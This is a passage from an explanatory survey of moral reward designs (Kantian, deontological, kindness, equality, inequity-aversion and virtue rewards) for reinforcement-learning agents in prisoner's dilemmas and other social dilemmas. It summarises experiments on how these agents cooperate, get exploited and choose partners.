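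If both agents play B, a utilitarian agent stays with it because switching alone would reduce the total payoff from 4 to 0. Raising the weight on the partner's payoff doesn't help, because the partner would lose from the switch too. Two utilitarian agents can therefore remain at 2 each indefinitely, although both would prefer 5. A full Kantian picks A whatever its partner does, and a partial Kantian switches away from B if 5κ > 2, or κ > 2/5. Alger and Weibull conclude that, in general, morality, unlike altruism, can remove inefficient equilibria from coordination games.

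The Kantian always picks A, so both agents get nothing until its partner does too. A selfish partner that learns has a good reason to pick A, since it then earns 5 instead of the 0 it would get from B. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner has no such reason to cooperate with a Kantian that always cooperates.

Acting alike can also be the wrong goal. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2021) discusses a puzzle in which 20 players may each submit their name for a prize, and a player wins only if nobody else submits. Nobody wins if everyone submits or if nobody does. The best shared rule is to submit with probability 1/20, which gives only about a 38% chance that anyone wins. If the group could appoint one member to submit, someone would win every time. Cleanup calls for a similar division of labour.

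Two Kantians can also fail to coordinate when two shared actions are equally good. If both payment systems yielded 5, each agent would have equal reason to adopt either, so they could choose different systems and get nothing.

Buyers and sellers cannot take the same actions, since one pays and the other works. Alger and Weibull handle such cases by having the agent evaluate a rule that covers both roles, as if the agent were equally likely to have either one.

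### Scaling everyone's contribution

The economist John Roemer proposed a different universal test for choices that come in amounts, such as how much to contribute to a shared project. An agent considers whether it would gain if everyone multiplied their contribution by the same factor. The pattern of contributions passes if no factor would raise the agent's payoff. As *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) points out, each agent still maximizes its own payoff, and the moral element is in the alternatives it considers.

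*Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) shows that the result depends on where the scale starts. In a simple case of the model with two players, each unit contributed is worth 1 to both, and contributing x units costs the contributor x²/2. A selfish player contributes 1 unit, because beyond that, contributing more costs it more than it gets back. If both players contribute the same amount, they do best at 2 units each.

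Suppose the Kantian measures contributions from zero and meets a selfish player. The contributions that pass the test are about 1.62 units from the Kantian and 1 from the selfish player. Cutting both by the same fraction would lower the Kantian's payoff, so it sees no reason to give less. But the selfish player would not actually cut its contribution, so the Kantian gives more than is good for it to avoid a loss that would never happen.

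Now suppose the Kantian measures only what each player gives above the selfish level of 1. The selfish player's extra contribution is 0, and any multiple of 0 is still 0. The Kantian can no longer count on its partner's contribution changing along with its own, so its best choice is the selfish one, and it gives 1 as well. When two Kantians meet, both have something to scale, and 2 units each still passes the test. The payoffs are:

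| Pair | Measured from zero | Measured from the selfish level |
|---|---|---|
| Two Kantians | 2 each | 2 each |
| Kantian and selfish player | 1.31 and 2.12 | 1.5 each |
| Two selfish players | 1.5 each | 1.5 each |

If the scale starts at zero, a selfish player among Kantians earns 2.12, while Kantians earn 2 from one another, so selfishness can spread. Starting the scale at the selfish level instead reduces the selfish player's earnings to 1.5, which prevents selfishness from spreading. Sloev and Lianos prove that in this version the Kantian type is evolutionarily stable and the selfish type is not. Kantians also apply the same test to everyone, whereas in some earlier proposals they abandoned it when they met selfish players.

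The result rests on two assumptions. First, Sloev and Lianos assume that two Kantians settle on the better pattern, although two who each give exactly 1 also pass the test, since neither has anything extra to scale. Second, a Kantian must be able to tell which kind of partner it has, because it gives 2 to one kind and 1 to the other.

Suppose agents in the running example could cooperate to any degree between 0 and 1. The choice of starting point makes no difference here, because a selfish agent contributes nothing and the selfish level is therefore zero. Two Kantians can sustain full cooperation, because scaling it down would hurt both, but a Kantian facing a defector passes Roemer's test only by contributing nothing. The test thus allows conditional cooperation, while Alger and Weibull's full Kantian, choosing single moves, keeps cooperating with the defector.

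### The distance from Kant

One could object that a one-line penalty is not deontological because it leaves out most of what Kant meant by duty. The agent refrains from defecting because defecting lowers its reward by 5, and Kant would not have counted that as acting from duty. If the designer adds the game payoff to the reward, an agent that could gain 6 by defecting would still come out ahead despite the penalty. The preference for defectors as partners is equally un-Kantian, because the agent treats its own wrongdoing as a quantity to minimize.

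The universal tests are open to similar doubts. Istrate notes that Roemer accepts that the link to Kant is loose, and that the approach can be read as *rule utilitarianism*, which judges acts by whether they follow the rules that would have the best results. Istrate also reports the objection that the approach involves magical thinking, because the agent chooses as if its decision could determine what others do. Fosgerau and Weibull's account of κ as a preference answers this objection for homo moralis, since an agent can care about what would happen if others acted as it does without expecting them to. But their account doesn't make the theory more Kantian, because the agent still ranks actions by their payoffs.

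Experiments on lying suggest that people care about more than payoffs. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews one in which a sender knows which of two divisions of money is better for a receiver and tells the receiver which to choose. Many senders told the truth even when lying would have paid them more, but people behaved differently when they chose directly between the same divisions without sending a message. The money was the same, so the difference must come from how people regard lying. A reward computed only from the amounts of money cannot capture this difference, however it weighs them, but a penalty can, because a designer can attach it to any act the system can detect, including a false statement. In this respect, the crude penalty is closer to the idea of a duty than the more elaborate formulas are.

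Tennant and colleagues present their deliberately simple agents as a starting point for more complex ones. But their experiments test only one rule, which limits what they can establish about deontological rewards in general, since another rule could lead to quite different conduct. For example, a designer could add a duty to withhold help from exploiters, which would be just as deontological, by also penalizing cooperation with a partner whose last move was to defect. Two agents trained on both penalties would no longer be indifferent after a defection, but they would again retaliate against each other's accidental defections.

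## Virtue rewards for kindness and equality

A virtue reward encourages an agent to act as someone with a good trait would, while a deontological penalty discourages particular wrongs. In their 2023 experiments, Tennant and colleagues tried one reward for kindness, one for equality and one that mixed the two.

### Kindness

The kindness reward, from which the kind agents described earlier learned, is a fixed bonus for cooperating:

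$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} \xi & \text{if the agent cooperates} \\ 0 & \text{if it defects} \end{cases}$$

Tennant and colleagues set ξ at 5, the same size as their deontological penalty. The agent needs to know only its own move, and it learns to cooperate with every partner, including one that always defects.

Kindness therefore breaks the tie that the deontological penalty leaves after a partner defects, but in the exploiter's favour.

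Adding the game payoff to the bonus doesn't make the agent more selective about whom it cooperates with. In the running example, cooperating with a cooperator then yields 3 + ξ, while defecting yields 4. Against a defector, cooperating yields ξ and defecting yields 1. Cooperation is therefore better in both cases if ξ is above 1 and worse in both if it is below 1. To get a conditional cooperator, the designer would have to give the bonus only when the partner's last move was to cooperate, which is closer to reciprocity than to kindness.

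### Equality

The equality reward compares the gap between the two payoffs with their sum:

$$\text{reward} = 1 - \frac{|\text{own payoff} - \text{partner's payoff}|}{\text{own payoff} + \text{partner's payoff}}$$

It is 1 when both agents earn the same and 0 when one of them earns everything. In the running example, the agents earn the same whenever they make the same move:

| The agent's equality reward | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
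|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 0 | 1 |

The equality reward turns the dilemma into a matching game, in which the agent does best by making the move it expects from its partner. The agent learns to cooperate with a steady cooperator and to defect against a steady defector. It can also learn to match a partner that alternates, because the reward depends on the partner's current move and not its last one. The deontological rule would lead it to make the opposite move from that partner each round.

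The equality reward protects the agent from exploitation but gives it no reason to prefer cooperation. Mutual defection and mutual cooperation both give a reward of 1 per round, or a discounted total of 10 with γ = 0.9. Two equality agents that have settled into mutual defection, with game payoffs of 1 each, would therefore not increase their own reward by moving to mutual cooperation, with payoffs of 3 each.

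Early training also gives equality agents little guidance. If a partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating and defecting bring the same average reward. In the 2023 experiments, every agent started by choosing moves at random, and two equality agents ended up defecting against each other in half the runs.

Dividing by the sum also makes the reward sensitive to money unrelated to the game. Suppose each agent receives an extra 100 every round. Exploitation then leaves one agent with 104 and the other with 100, and its equality score rises from 0 to 0.98. The loser is still 4 behind, but the incentive to avoid that outcome has almost vanished. Without the extra 1 that the running example gives everyone, mutual defection would leave both agents with 0, and the formula would divide zero by zero. A designer therefore has to decide what counts as a payoff before using this reward.

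### Mixing the two virtues

Kindness and equality agree about cooperators, since cooperating with one is both kind and equal. They conflict over defectors, where cooperating is kind and defecting is equal. The mixed reward settles the conflict with a weight β between 0 and 1:

$$\text{reward} = \beta \times \text{equality reward} + (1-\beta) \times \text{kindness bonus}$$

Tennant and colleagues scaled the kindness bonus down to 1 here, to match the range of the equality reward. Their 2023 payoffs also differed slightly from the running example, with 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for cooperating alone, 4 for defecting alone and 2 for mutual defection. When one agent exploits the other, the payoffs are therefore 4 and 1, and the equality score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

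| The agent's mixed reward | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | 1 − 0.6β |
| Agent defects | 0.4β | β |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is always better. Against a defector, it is better if 1 − 0.6β > β, so cooperation is the best move against everyone as long as β, the weight on equality, is below 0.625. Tennant and colleagues presented results for β = 0.5, where cooperating with a defector earns a reward of 0.7 and defecting earns 0.5. Their mixed agents therefore behaved almost exactly like kind ones, and only very high values of β made them more defensive.

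When β is between 0.625 and 1, the mixed reward has an advantage over both of its parts. At β = 0.8, for example, the agent defects against defectors, but its reward is 1 for mutual cooperation and only 0.8 for mutual defection. It also cooperates in a single round if it estimates at least a 29% chance that its partner will cooperate, whereas a pure equality agent needs at least a 50% chance.

However, the right weight depends on the game. With the running example's payoffs, the threshold falls from 0.625 to 0.5, so an agent with β = 0.5 would be indifferent about how to treat a defector.

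### Inequity aversion

An older way to reward fairness is to subtract a penalty for inequality from the game payoff. The idea comes from economics. In experiments, many people free-ride when cooperation is voluntary, yet groups keep cooperating once members can punish free-riders, even though punishing costs the punisher money. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) shows that both results can be explained if some people dislike unequal outcomes and the rest are selfish.

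For two agents, their formula amounts to

$$\text{reward} = \text{own payoff} - e \times \text{amount behind} - g \times \text{amount ahead}$$

where at least one of the two amounts is always zero. The weights e and g stand for envy and guilt, the informal names for disliking being behind and disliking being ahead. (Economists usually write them as α and β.) In the running example, exploitation puts one agent 4 ahead of the other:

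| The agent's inequity-averse reward | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | −4e |
| Agent defects | 4 − 4g | 1 |

Against a cooperator, the agent cooperates if 3 > 4 − 4g, or g > 1/4, where g is the guilt weight. Against a defector, it defects whatever the weights are, because defecting gives a reward of 1 and cooperating gives at most 0. A guilt weight above 1/4 therefore produces a conditional cooperator.

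In any donation game, defecting against a cooperator gains the agent c and opens a gap of b + c, so the condition is

$$g > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

This threshold is lower than the one for utilitarian and Kantian agents, which is c/b, or 1/3 in the running example. Those agents count only the benefit b, while the inequity-averse agent counts the whole gap. Adding the same amount to both agents' payoffs makes no difference, because the gap stays the same.

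When g is above 1/4, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, meaning that neither agent would gain by switching alone. Under inequity aversion, each agent receives 3 for mutual cooperation and only 1 for mutual defection, whereas the equality reward is the same for both outcomes.

Agents can still have difficulty reaching the better outcome. With g = 0.5 and no envy, an agent cooperates in a single round if it thinks its partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate. With e = 0.5 as well, it needs to be more than 75% sure, because envy makes being exploited worse. Fehr and Schmidt argued that people's envy tends to be stronger than their guilt. If the agents were the same, they would always need to be more than 50% sure to start cooperating.

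### Inequity-averse agents in longer games

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) adapted the formula to games with many steps, where agents earn rewards at different times. Each agent has a running total of its rewards that decays slightly at every step, and the penalties depend on the differences between these totals.

A gap lowers the agent's reward at every step until it closes, so small weights can have large effects. Suppose the total keeps 95% of its value from one step to the next. If eating an apple puts an agent one point ahead of everyone else, the gap adds up to 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …, or 20 points, as it shrinks. A guilt weight of 0.05 then subtracts 20 × 0.05 = 1 point, as much as the agent gained from the apple. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a guilt weight of 0.05 and an envy weight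 of 5.

Groups of five agents trained in Cleanup and in Harvest, an apple-picking game in which regrowth depends on how many apples remain nearby. A spot with at least three apples near it had a 5% chance of growing a new one at each step, a spot with one had a 0.5% chance, and a spot with none stayed bare. In both games an agent could fine another, which reduced its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

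In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents collected many apples, with two agents regularly cleaning the river. Cleaning directly relieves guilt because it grows apples for agents that have fallen behind. An envious agent can fine a free-rider, but the fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest the results were nearly the reverse. Guilt helped only slightly, while a single envious agent among five could make the harvest sustainable by fining agents that ate too much. But the fines used up much of what the group gained.

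In both games, the benefits disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, which suggests that inequity aversion works partly as an early warning. A learner may struggle to connect an apple it eats now with a bare orchard hundreds of steps later, but the penalty for being ahead begins immediately.

Hughes and colleagues also noted that their guilty agents were quite exploitable and had to make up most of the group to succeed. In the two-player result, an inequity-averse agent defects against defectors, and it can withhold help from the exploiter alone. Agents that clean the river can't single out exploiters this way, because a clean river grows apples for everyone, including those that never clean it.

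More recent experiments show a problem with judging inequality only by past rewards. In Cleanup, an agent that has just eaten appears much better off than one that has been cleaning, even if the cleaner is about to eat. When Mohamed and colleagues gave inequity-averse agents the others' true payoffs and a strong penalty for being ahead, the agents stopped eating altogether. In Commons Harvest, where fines were as harsh as in the 2018 games, such agents nearly stopped harvesting or fired at one another. The group's total payoff fell to −1,935, far below what selfish learners earned.

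The fair division of apples and cleaning that Mohamed and colleagues achieved in Cleanup depended on adding a forecast of each agent's upcoming rewards to its past rewards. This kept cleaners from appearing worse off than they were. But when each agent could see only the area around itself, the forecast produced false gaps between agents, and cooperation collapsed.

### When agents are unequal to begin with

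Inequity aversion treats every gap as a sign that someone has behaved badly, which is reasonable only if equal conduct brings equal payoffs. Suppose one of two agents in the running example receives an extra 5 each round, whatever happens. It is now always ahead:

| Moves (richer agent, poorer agent) | Richer agent's payoff | Poorer agent's payoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 8 | 3 | 5 |
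| Cooperate, defect | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Defect, cooperate | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Both defect | 6 | 1 | 5 |

Whatever the richer agent does, the poorer one gains 1 by defecting and also narrows the gap by 4, so envy adds 4e to its incentive to defect. The richer agent loses 1 by cooperating but narrows the gap by 4, so it cooperates even with a defector if its guilt weight is above 1/4. The same reward that makes equal agents cooperate conditionally therefore leads the poorer agent to exploit the richer one when they are unequal.

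Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, found similar failures in a version of Harvest where five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners were penalized so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. Under a reward based on social value orientation, the low earners instead targeted high earners with a beam that removed them from the game for 25 steps.

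Demir and colleagues' main remedy is to measure each agent's success on its own scale, from its lowest running total so far to its highest. If the single-round payoffs in the example above were scaled this way, both agents would score 0.75 for mutual cooperation and 0.25 for mutual defection, which would cancel the extra 5. In their Harvest experiment, both kinds of agent then cooperated more and the targeted attacks stopped. However, the reward no longer reflects the original inequality. That seems right if the inequality comes from the agents' roles, but the scaling would also ignore a higher range that an agent had gained through past exploitation.

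### Virtues as adjustable traits

A virtue is usually more flexible than a bonus for one action. Aristotle placed each virtue between two vices, and *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) represents that range with numbers from −1 to +1. Courage runs from cowardice to recklessness, generosity from selfishness to selflessness, and honesty from deceit to truthfulness.

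Stenseke's agents live on an island and cross bridges every day to look for food on four others, only one of which has any at a given time. Finding it brings 1.25 units, and each agent eats 1 unit a day. An agent has a 10% chance of falling into the water on its way out. Its virtues decide how it responds to others:

- It tries to rescue a drowning agent if its courage exceeds the strength of the current, which varies. A failed rescue kills both.
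- It gives food to an agent that begs if its generosity is above 0.
- It tells others where the food is if its honesty is above 0, and misleads them if it is below.

After each response, a reward raises or lowers the virtue involved. Stenseke compared a selfish reward, a reward based on other agents' praise and blame, and one that combined selfish and selfless aims. In some runs, agents could also copy the virtues of an exemplar, an agent that had accumulated more of the same kind of reward. Each population had 100 agents that all learned from the same reward for 1,000 days. Results are averages over ten runs.

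| Reward | Death rate | Death rate with exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None (no learning) | 2.45 | not tested |
| Selfish | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless combined | 1.84 | 1.80 |

The combined reward kept the most agents alive. Praise and blame did only a little better than no learning, partly because they encouraged reckless rescues and gifts that left the giver with too little. Learning from exemplars made selfish populations worse, because their members copied the agents that had been most successful at acting selfishly.

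New agents replaced those that died and usually inherited the average of two other agents' virtues. Without learning, average courage fell to −0.45 and average generosity to −0.28, because the most self-sacrificing agents died more often.

Agents with these virtues adjust to circumstances, such as the strength of the current, but not to the other agent's past behavior. A generous agent feeds any agent that begs, even one that lied to it that morning. Every population learned from a single reward, so the experiment could not test how generous agents would fare among selfish ones.

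Stenseke anticipated the objection that his design is really consequentialism, since the agents learn from outcomes. He answers that outcomes guide the learning, but the agent's character produces its actions. But the same could be said of any trained policy, including a utilitarian agent's. His design is more distinctive in representing each trait as a separate number that a designer can inspect.

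### Whether a reward can make an agent virtuous

In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) object to reducing several moral considerations to one number, which can hide the trade-offs between them and encourage an agent to raise its score in ways the designer did not intend. In a simple case, equality agents that settle into mutual defection get a perfect score for an outcome nobody wanted.

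They also ask whether good conduct lasts. They regard a virtue as a stable disposition that persists when incentives, partners or circumstances change. A kind agent keeps cooperating as long as it learns from the kindness reward. If its owner later has it learn from earnings instead, and its partners always cooperate, it will learn to defect. Learning stability doesn't cover this case because it takes the reward as given.

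As one remedy, Ghasemi and Crowley suggest keeping a separate score for each value. In the running example, cooperating against a defector scores 1 for kindness and 0 for equality, while defecting scores 0 and 1. Neither move is better on both values, so the designer has to choose between them explicitly, whereas the mixed reward makes that choice implicitly through β. They also propose that agents learn from imperfect exemplars, and that designers draw on other ethical traditions, such as Confucian ideas about the duties of a role.

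Another remedy, *affinity-based learning*, acts on the policy directly. The designer specifies how often a virtuous agent would take each action, and training subtracts a penalty for departing from that pattern:

$$\text{objective} = \text{expected reward} - \lambda \times \text{mean squared departure}$$

Suppose the pattern is to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, and the reward is the game payoff. With a cooperator, an agent that cooperates with probability p gives up p points a round and incurs a penalty of λ(1 − p)². Ignoring effects on later rounds, its best choice is p = 1 − 1/(2λ) if λ is at least 1/2. At λ = 5 it cooperates 90% of the time, and at λ = 1 only half the time. With a defector, defecting both gives the higher payoff and follows the pattern. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) proposes using this method to train individual virtues and then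 combining them, so that an agent might act bravely in some situations and honourably in others.

Ghasemi and Crowley propose combining such policies in layers. The first layer blocks actions that break fixed safety rules, and the second chooses between a virtue-based policy and a utilitarian one depending on the situation. They have not tested this framework.

Probably none of this escapes the original objection. The affinity penalty is still subtracted from a reward, with λ setting its weight, and an agent with separate scores must still choose one action. Ghasemi and Crowley themselves ask whether standard reinforcement learning can avoid reducing everything to a single number.

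Their emphasis on lasting dispositions is more useful, because it suggests testing whether an agent's conduct holds when its partners or incentives change. But persistence is a good sign only if the disposition was right to begin with. If a tester replaced an unconditionally kind agent's cooperative partner with an exploiter, the agent would keep cooperating and pass the test, but it would earn 0 a round from then on.

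## Experiments that train agents with different moral rewards together

What an agent learns depends on its partners as well as its reward. Tennant and colleagues trained agents with different moral rewards against one another, first in fixed pairs (2023) and then in a population of 16 agents that chose whom to play with (2024).

### Fixed pairs in three games

The first study had six kinds of agent: selfish, utilitarian, deontological, equality, kind and mixed. Tennant and colleagues trained every possible pairing for 10,000 rounds and repeated each 100 times. Each agent kept a table of value estimates and could see both players' last moves. All moves were random at the start, and the share of random moves fell steadily to zero.

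Each pair played a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a *volunteer's dilemma*. In the volunteer's dilemma, which game theorists also call chicken, someone has to do an unpleasant job, and both players do worst if nobody does it.

| An agent's payoff | Both cooperate | It cooperates alone | It defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
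| Stag hunt | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

A selfish agent may defect out of greed in the volunteer's dilemma, out of fear in the stag hunt, and for both reasons in the prisoner's dilemma.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. It exploited the utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents in 100% of runs. When it played another selfish agent or an equality agent, both defected. The four types it exploited cooperated with one another in every run of all three games. When agents have only two moves, quite different moral theories can lead to the same behavior.

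Only the equality agent protected itself from the selfish one, but it was a worse partner for everyone else. Two equality agents defected on each other in half the runs, and equality agents exploited the four cooperative types in 15–20% of runs. The exploitation resulted from unfinished learning. When Tennant and colleagues trained the equality agents for longer, the agents slowly learned to cooperate fully. That makes sense with a partner that always cooperates, because only cooperation then gives equal payoffs. There is less reason to expect it between two equality agents, since mutual defection already earns both the full reward.

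Selfish agents cooperated more in the other two games. In the table, "cooperative agent" means any of the four types that the selfish agent exploited in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Pair and outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Volunteer's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent exploits a cooperative agent | 100% | 56–57% | up to 43% |
| Selfish and cooperative agents both cooperate | 0% | over 40% | over 55% |
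| Selfish and equality agents both cooperate | 0% | 34% | 45% |
| Two equality agents both defect | 50% | 40% | 48% |

Tennant and colleagues attribute the improvement to the payoffs, which remove either fear or greed. But the selfish agents' incentives don't fit the results very well. Against a partner that always cooperates, a selfish agent in the volunteer's dilemma gets 5 for defecting and 4 for cooperating, so it should always defect. In the stag hunt, it gets 4 for defecting and 5 for cooperating, so it should always cooperate. Yet in both games, the runs split roughly evenly between defection and cooperation.

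The likely reason is that agents play at random at the start. Against a random partner, cooperating and defecting both give an average payoff of 3 in the volunteer's dilemma and the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 3, so the agent learns early on to defect. By the time the partner cooperated steadily in the other two games, the selfish agent was exploring much less and had fewer chances to find the better move. With more training, it might exploit its partners more in the volunteer's dilemma and less in the stag hunt.

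Tennant and colleagues also compared the total payoff, the lower payoff and how equal the two payoffs were. Utilitarian agents did not produce a higher total than the deontological, kind or mixed ones. Equality agents produced less equality than those four types in all three games, partly because they sometimes exploited cooperative partners.

A cooperative agent raises the total payoff even when its partner is selfish. In the prisoner's dilemma used in the 2023 study, two defectors get a total of 4, while a cooperator and a defector get 5. But only the defector benefits. Its payoff rises from 2 to 4, while the cooperator's falls from 2 to 1.

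### Sixteen agents that choose their partners

For the 2024 study, Tennant and colleagues left out the mixed agent and added four antisocial types, each of which reverses one of the moral rewards:

- The anti-utilitarian agent tries to make the combined payoff as small as possible.
- The malicious deontological agent earns a reward for defecting against a partner whose last move was to cooperate.
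- The inequality agent tries to make the two payoffs unequal.
- The aggressive agent earns a reward for every defection.

These and the selfish, utilitarian, deontological, equality and kind agents made nine types in total. Tennant and colleagues built nine populations, each with eight agents of one type and one agent of every other type. They ran each population 20 times for 30,000 episodes, using the payoffs from the running example.

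In each episode, every agent looked at the last move of each of the other 15 agents, chose one of them and played a single round with it. An agent chosen by several others played several rounds. Each agent had one neural network for choosing partners and another for choosing moves, and both learned from the same reward. A reward meant to guide an agent's moves therefore also affected its choice of partners.

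Cooperation was highest where utilitarian or kind agents were in the majority, at about 70% by the end. A deontological majority produced about 60%. In all three populations, ten of the 16 agents (62.5%) had rewards that favour steady cooperation (the eight in the majority and one of each of the other two types). The difference between 60% and 70% therefore probably depends on who played with whom. An equality majority produced less cooperation than these three, and an anti-utilitarian majority produced the least.

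The cooperative types also learned at different speeds. Deontological agents cooperated almost all the time from very early on. Utilitarian agents took longer, and cooperation in their population stayed at around 60% for the first 10,000 episodes. One reason may be that the utilitarian reward depends on both players' moves. An agent gets a reward of 4 whether it defects against a cooperator or cooperates with a defector, so it has to separate the effect of its own move from the effect of its partner's.

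Kind agents defected more often for a period, although their reward was 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting throughout. Cooperation in their population fell to about 60% around episode 9,000 before recovering to 70%. Tennant and colleagues link the decline to a stage when defectors were more likely to attract partners.

The learning method could also have contributed. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, a kind agent that always cooperates has an expected total reward of 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500. Defecting once reduces this total by 5, or 1%, so a small error in the network's estimates can make defection look better. The reward makes cooperation stable in theory, but a learning agent can still depart from it in practice for thousands of episodes.

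### How the selfish agents responded

Selfish agents mostly defected, no matter which type of agent was in the majority. In the mostly utilitarian population, their cooperation rate fell to 10% in the second half of training. They had little reason to change when so many other agents would cooperate regardless.

The exception was the population with an equality majority, where the lone selfish agent learned to cooperate nearly 40% of the time, about as often as the equality agents. Tennant and colleagues conclude that equality agents can steer a selfish learner towards cooperation. This fits the incentives, because an equality agent tries to match its partner, so a selfish agent that defects risks a payoff of 1 in later rounds instead of 3.

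The effect is modest, though. The 40% figure is an average over 20 runs with one selfish agent in each, so the agent may have cooperated 40% of the time in every run, or nearly always in some runs and hardly ever in others. The equality agents also defected against each other about as often as they cooperated. Even in their own population, the average equality score stayed below 0.7, where 1 means equal payoffs.

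Selfish and antisocial agents generally earned more game payoff than agents with prosocial rewards. The lower payoff in each pair averaged around 1.5 in the utilitarian and kind populations, was also high in the equality population, and was between 0.5 and 1 in the others. Deontological agents had the lowest game payoff of all nine types, although they often scored very well on their own moral reward.

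### Why deontological agents chose defectors

In the population with a deontological majority, the deontological agents mostly picked the anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents as partners, and those partners defected against them. This preference follows from the rule and the way the agents learned:

1. Under the rule, an agent cannot wrong a partner that has just defected.
2. A deontological agent sometimes defects by accident, either because it has not yet learned the rule or because it still makes random moves. With a cooperator, an accident costs it 5. With a defector, it costs nothing.
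3. The network that chooses partners learns from the same penalties, so its value estimates for cooperators fall slightly below those for defectors.
4. Nothing pulls the estimates back up. The agent's game payoff falls from 3 to 0 when it chooses a defector over a cooperator, but the game payoff is not part of its reward.

The pattern then sustains itself because a steady defector's last move is nearly always a defection, which keeps it a safe choice for deontological agents. Deontological agents are risky partners for each other, since their last move is nearly always to cooperate. As a result, they received less than half of all partner selections in the population where they were the majority.

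Aggressive agents benefited especially from this. If all eight deontological agents chose the same aggressive agent in one episode, it would collect 32 points from them, and they would get nothing. They would choose it again, because exploitation carries no penalty for the victim or the exploiter.

Adding the game payoff to the reward should reverse the preference. An agent trained on the sum, with 5% of its moves random, would receive a reward of about 2.9 per round with a steady cooperator, even after occasional penalties, and just under 1 with a steady defector.

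The other rewards also affect the choice of partner in ways that have little to do with morality. The next table gives each agent's reward per round once it has learned its best move against a partner that never changes:

| Agent | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 4 | 1 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 4 |
| Deontological | 0 (−0.125 with random moves) | 0 |
| Kind | 5 | 5 |
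| Equality | 1 | 1 |

Only the selfish and utilitarian agents among these five have a reason to seek out cooperators. A kind agent gets its bonus with any partner, and an equality agent needs only a partner whose next move it can predict. Most of the moral agents therefore do little to discourage defection through their choice of partner. In the selfish-majority population, Tennant and colleagues found that many of the other agents chose selfish partners about as often as other types, even though the selfish agents defected frequently.

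### Partner choice among selfish learners

Partner choice can produce much more cooperation when every agent is selfish. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) used the same payoffs and a similar procedure, but trained all agents on the game payoff alone. The agents learned to defect when paired at random, but when they chose their own partners, most of their interactions ended in mutual cooperation.

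This took about 15,000 episodes. At first the agents had not learned to tell good partners from bad, so cooperating brought no future benefit and nearly all of them defected. After about 2,500 episodes they had learned to find cooperators, mainly in order to exploit them. But being chosen more often gave cooperators more chances to earn rewards. From around episode 5,000, agents increasingly learned to retaliate against partners that had just defected, which made exploitation less rewarding. By episode 10,000, about 90% of the agents chosen as partners had cooperated in their last round, and mutual cooperation had become the most common outcome.

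Most agents ended up as conditional cooperators, which copied their partner's last move. However, an agent that punished a defector then had a defection as its own last move, so others were less likely to choose it as a partner. During the transition, agents that always cooperated earned the most, because they avoided this disadvantage while others punished defectors. But without the punishers, defection would have become advantageous again.

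Selfish learners can teach one another to cooperate, but in the 2024 study they mostly defected when half the population consisted of other types. The moral agents probably contributed to this. In an all-selfish society, an exploited agent can learn to retaliate because retaliation raises its reward. A utilitarian or kind agent has no such reason, so exploiters can keep returning to it. The antisocial agents may also have made cooperation less rewarding. Tennant and colleagues did not train an all-selfish population in their own setup, so different procedures could explain some of the gap.

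*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) shows mathematically when partner choice can help selfish learners that do not retaliate. In the model, each agent cooperates with some probability, regardless of its partner's past moves, and learns by shifting that probability towards moves that have brought more reward. If pairs always stay together, or always split up after a round, the population on average moves to full defection from any starting point.

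The outcome can change if pairs stay together only after both cooperate. Cooperating then gives an agent a chance to keep a good partner, which is valuable only if a new partner would probably be worse. For episodes of two rounds, the total advantage of cooperating over defecting is

$$b \times \text{variance} - 2c$$

where the variance measures how much agents differ in their probability of cooperating. The 2c is the cost of cooperating in both rounds, and the first term is the gain from a better partner in the second. If all agents cooperate equally often, the variance is zero and nobody benefits from keeping a partner.

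The variance of the agents' cooperation probabilities is at most 1/4, which it reaches only when half the agents always cooperate and half always defect. With b = 3 and c = 1, the advantage is at most 3/4 − 2 = −1.25, so two rounds are too few in the running example. Longer episodes make the condition easier to meet because a good partnership keeps producing benefits.

The reverse rule, under which pairs stay together only after both defect, gives the same advantage over two rounds because it keeps defectors paired with each other. The deontological agents, by contrast, repeatedly chose defectors and then cooperated with them, which gave defectors a steady supply of partners to exploit.

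### What agents know about one another

Tennant and colleagues gave every agent an accurate record of everyone's last move, but agents in a real market may know much less. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) used 30 agents and the same payoffs to test how much of this information selfish learners need.

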